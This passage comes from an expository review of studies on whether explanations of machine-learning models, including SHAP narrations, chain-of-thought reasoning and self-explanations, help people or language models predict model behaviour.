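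With seven people and no test, these figures can show only that the text made the charts feel clearer. The same caution applies to the XAIstories studies, in which people found narratives convincing. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people produced and interpreted charts and SHAP values without added text. At least 80% completed each task. Beginners tended to rate the explanations higher than experts did, although with so few people the difference could be chance (p = 0.082). Experts more often complained of missing detail, so beginners' higher ratings may partly reflect lower expectations.

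*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a larger study, did test what people understood. It began with interviews of nine people about a neural network that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. Four of them misread the SHAP values, assuming that these showed whether to raise or lower a feature that had reduced the score. SHAP values don't show this, because the effect of a further change depends on the shape of the model.

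Giving the interviewees several explanations at once did not reliably correct such mistakes. Some thought a second explanation confirmed the wrong conclusion they had drawn from the first. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation did not reliably help either, because it never showed people what was wrong with their reasoning.

The team then ran an experiment with 316 people. Each saw either SHAP values or a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. One group had only the explanation and a short note about its purpose. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when a question could not be answered from the explanation. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that contained the answer. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of them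 was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states limits | Chatbot also supplies another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot groups seem to have gained a real understanding of what the explanation covers, because with SHAP they also did better on the questions that had an answer, where "cannot tell" would have been wrong. However, they spent five or six minutes longer on the study, and they may have learned that "cannot tell" was often the right answer.

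With the full chatbot, the overall score rose from 49% to 76% for SHAP and from 40% to 72% for the curves, but people did not find the explanations significantly easier to understand. When the chatbot only stated the limits of the SHAP values, people answered more questions correctly than the group without a chatbot but rated the explanations as less detailed. A company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore drop a warning that helped customers understand them.

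Xuan and colleagues' chatbot used a language model to interpret questions and word replies, but its statements about each explanation's limits came from a prepared description, and ordinary software calculated the numbers. The benefit may not carry over to a chatbot that makes up its own account of those limits.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gave the same test to one group that read a sparse model and another that read a generated description of that model. Siu and colleagues asked readers the same questions about every form, but their English version was a literal translation, not a generated description. The disease-risk study included a printed model and a sentence, but the sentence described one person's result, and the questions differed between the two. Researchers who test generated descriptions have mostly used language models as readers.

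Such an experiment would be simple to set up with the message classifier. One group would get the four-line rule list and another the phrase "complains about not getting a reply". Both would predict the classifier's output for the same new messages, half of them marked, before and after seeing the explanation. The researchers would also need to know how accurate the predictions would be if readers applied each explanation without mistakes. With the figures assumed earlier, that would be about 91% for the rule list and about 75% for the phrase as the crowd understands it. If the two groups then scored 76% and 74%, the rule list's advantage would be only 2 points in practice, compared with a possible 16.

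Each message should go to several people, so the researchers can also measure how often readers of the same explanation disagree. A "cannot tell" option would show whether readers of the phrase notice when it does not determine the answer.

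## What a language model can predict from each form

In the experiment proposed for the message classifier, a language model could take the place of the human readers. It would see a question, another model's answer to it and a second, related question, and predict how that model will answer the second one. Then it would predict again with an explanation of the first answer. The score is

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

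Researchers call this a counterfactual simulation test because the second question shows what the model does with a different input. As in the tests with people, a prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer.

A language model can easily make thousands of predictions, so researchers can compare many kinds of explanation on the same questions. But if an explanation improves the predictions, that shows only that it contained something useful the predictor didn't already have, which may not be information about the model being explained.

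### Key sentences, key words and reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested six kinds of explanation on three small open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or replied "NA" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage, and used GPT-5-mini as the predictor.

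Four of the explanations came from feature attribution. A program altered parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most influenced the answer. A fixed template then named the sentence, the word or both, or GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same material as one fluent sentence. The other two came from the models themselves: a reason given after the answer, and step-by-step reasoning written before it. The table shows the gain in exactly matching answers, in percentage points:

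| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with the key sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template with the key word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Template with both | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Length doesn't explain these differences. For Llama, the fluent rewrites and the step-by-step reasoning both averaged about 31 words.

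A better explanation is that the predictor never saw the passage. Its prompt contained the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. A template that quotes a sentence from the passage therefore supplies facts as well as information about the model. In one example, the key sentence mentions both an invention the engineer Arthur Woolf made in 1804 and an engine he patented in 1805. The fluent rewrite mentions only the patent, and the key-word template gives only "Arthur", so only the full sentence would help if the next question were about 1804.

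For Llama, quoting a randomly chosen sentence produced an average gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the key sentence. Hong and Roth take this as evidence that the attribution method finds something specific to the model. They may be right, but the key sentence could also help more because it contains more of the kind of facts people ask about.

In another of their experiments, the reader also had the passage. They trained a small model to imitate each of the three models' answers, either from the answers alone or from the answers and explanations together, then tested it on new questions. Adding the key-sentence explanations changed the share of exact matches by −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Learning from explanations is a different task from reading them, but these results suggest that the key sentence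 stops helping once the reader has the passage.

The benefit also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini in the original test on Llama, the gain from the key sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9 points.

### Reasoning borrowed from another model

To find out how much of the reasoning was specific to one model, Hong and Roth had GPT-5-mini predict each model with the help of another model's reasoning:

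| Model to predict | Gain from its own reasoning | Gain from the other two models' reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

Another model's reasoning produced an average gain of 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 for a model's own reasoning, so about 90% of the benefit did not depend on whose reasoning it was. All three models had read the same passage, and a description of its contents helps predict any of them.

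For example, one question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the predictor guessed 1890. Given the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly switched to "NA". Any model that read the passage carefully would have given that answer.

The 24-point gain is weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning shows how Llama in particular reaches its answers, because only about two points of the average gain seem specific to the model. The reasoning would still be useful to someone who has to predict the answers without seeing the passage.

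### Words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases

Longer pieces of text also worked better in an experiment in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, where the predictor did receive the whole input. The models being explained classify whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

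The researchers trained a new model for each kind of highlighting to copy the original model's outputs, with the highlights added to its input. They kept the number of highlighted words the same across the three kinds. Highlighting pairs of phrases helped most in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset, model and attribution method. It improved the copy's F1 score by up to 7.9 points over a copy trained without highlights.

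The 2024 experiment used BERT and BART, which are much older and smaller than today's language models. The copy also had to predict outputs for the same inputs that the explanations covered, so the choice of phrases may have revealed some of the answers. This is less of a risk when the explanation and the prediction concern different questions.

### Adding a narration to the numbers

Language models can turn SHAP values into written explanations that other language models rate highly. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations also help a reader do anything. They returned to their earlier forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and kept XGBoost, the forecasting model whose explanations had received the best ratings. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers.

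The team collected 2,730 judgments on 60 weeks. In the comparisons below, the readers always had the SHAP values, and only some also had the text. In the task with worked examples, the texts accompanied the examples but not the new week.

| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Guess how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
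| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Guess the error for a new week after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, ordinary inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable, unfamiliar inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but 60 weeks are too few to detect a small benefit, so the texts may still have helped. The task with changed inputs is the only one of the five that involves predicting the model's output on a new input. For that task, the data are consistent with anything from slightly lower odds of a correct prediction to more than double the odds. SHAP values are not designed to show how large a forecast's error is, so neither the values nor a narration of them could be expected to help much in estimating it.

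Readers' confidence rose, but the text accounted for only a small part of the increase. Their average confidence was 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they guessed the error from the inputs and the forecast alone. It rose to 3.81 with SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and to 3.92 when the text was added, though this last increase could be due to chance.

The placebo experiment gives clearer evidence about the text itself. Some readers received a narration written for a different week:

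| Text | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The right text raised confidence significantly, and the wrong text raised it by an amount just short of significance (p = 0.051). Neither confidence nor accuracy differed significantly between the two texts. The readers could have noticed that the wrong text described another week by comparing it with the SHAP values in the same prompt. Their confidence seems to have depended more on having a text than on its content.

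The result for unfamiliar inputs is more worrying, because readers spotted fewer unreliable forecasts when they had a narration. Lukassen and colleagues changed the figures for earlier weeks so that use looked far too low in the cold season and far too high in the warm season. XGBoost still produced forecasts, SHAP still divided them among the features, and the language models still wrote fluent narrations. Readers recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narration, but only 15% with one.

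On ordinary weeks, the text reduced false alarms from 5% to 1.7%. It therefore made the readers less likely to flag weeks of either kind, when they already flagged far too few. If both kinds of week were equally common, the text would lower overall accuracy from 62.5% to 56.7%.

A narration can be accurate about every SHAP value and still make an absurd input look normal. Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking separately whether an input is unusual and, if it is, showing a warning before the narration. A similar warning helped people correct the apartment-price model's mistakes.

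### When models explain their own decisions

The evidence is more favourable when language models explain their own decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted the first model's decision about another patient, whose record differed from the first patient's in at most two features.

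There were seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each. The team divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it. The gain is 5 percentage points and the normalised gain is 25%, because the explanation removes a quarter of the errors.

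Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% after normalisation. The average normalised gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

The predictors in this study always saw the full description of both patients, but they didn't know the model's criteria, which an explanation could supply. For example, an explanation that gives a patient's age as the main reason for the model's output is useful when the next patient is 20 years older. In the electricity experiments, the readers already had the SHAP values, and the text mostly repeated them. This difference is probably the main reason the two studies reached different conclusions.

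The studies also differ in sample size. With changed electricity inputs, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 57.9%, a normalised gain of about 10%. This is just below the lowest result in Mayne and colleagues' study, but it came from 60 weeks rather than 7,000 pairs, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Explanations help when they add something the predictor doesn't have, and there are too few data to tell whether narrating SHAP values adds a little beyond the values themselves.

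Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. But the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, much like the borrowed reasoning about Wikipedia passages. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of how such cases are decided, which another capable model can write.

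Across the ten models for which the team reports figures, explanations misled every predictor in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

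An explanation can lead to correct predictions and still leave out a cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a model's reasoning may be detailed enough for an observer to reproduce its answer, yet not mention a hint in the prompt that influenced that answer.

### Predicting from descriptions of internal activity

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of what happens inside a model. They began with unexpected behaviour, mostly in real users' conversations with chatbots. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names apparently caused the error, because it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

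The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The researchers had already made the edit and rerun the model, so they knew the answer. They used only edits that had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. An AI agent investigating the behaviour had considered all these edits worth trying, so even those that made little or no difference were plausible.

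In some runs, the predictor could also consult one of three tools that read the model's activations:

- a sparse autoencoder with labelled features
- a natural language autoencoder (NLA)
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations

None of the tools improved predictions overall compared with reading the conversation alone. This held for both models the team studied, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus as the predictor. The tools improved some predictions, but cases where they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor offset those improvements.

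The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but hardly ever connected the two. A language model found an explicit statement of cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This fits Šekrst and Geld's criticism that such descriptions identify a state without explaining its role.

The tools had helped auditors find secrets that researchers had trained into models, where a suspicious concept showed up in the activations but nowhere in the conversation, so the result does not mean they are useless. In ordinary conversations, the cause is often in the prompt, which the predictor already has. Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined the causes that Anthropic's NLA team had found, including the faulty data behind the unexpected Russian answers. In each published case, Opus could guess the cause from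 a description of the behaviour alone.

When models were trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations helped weak predictors on new cases but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A better predictor may therefore gain less from an explanation, or even become less accurate, because it starts with more correct predictions that the explanation could change to wrong ones.

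Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of special self-knowledge either. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This is a reason not to rely heavily on the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, though it doesn't directly contradict their result, which concerned written explanations from models without this training.

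### Can machine readers replace people?

Before comparing the six kinds of explanation, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven variations on each of 50 questions.

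The volunteers' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language models seemed to benefit far more. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1.

Much of this difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to guess every time, and a blind guess at a yes-or-no answer has an even chance of being right. The language models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted this as a wrong answer. The table shows GPT-3.5's results for one set of questions, in which the variations included extra background facts and the explanations were GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning:

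| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 67.4% | 94.8% |
| Correct when it guessed | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Correct out of all questions | 60.3% | 81.8% |

The overall score rose by more than 21 points because the explanation made GPT-3.5 guess more often, even though its guesses became slightly less accurate. A person forced to guess from the start could not have improved in this way.

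The volunteers and a language model also often made different predictions. On the questions that the volunteers answered, the model gave the same yes-or-no answer as they did only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. That is close to the 57% agreement expected if one reader is right 63% of the time, another is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

Judging by their comments, the volunteers did best when the explanation contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. They gained little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. Some also abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing but irrelevant detail, such as a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs.

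The language models used as readers in this study are old, and later tests avoid its scoring problem. In the Wikipedia test, for example, "NA" was one of the answers the models could give, so predicting it could be correct. But that test had no human readers. It found that a quoted key sentence works much better than a fluent rewrite for language models that cannot see the passage, and people who can see it may rank the two differently.
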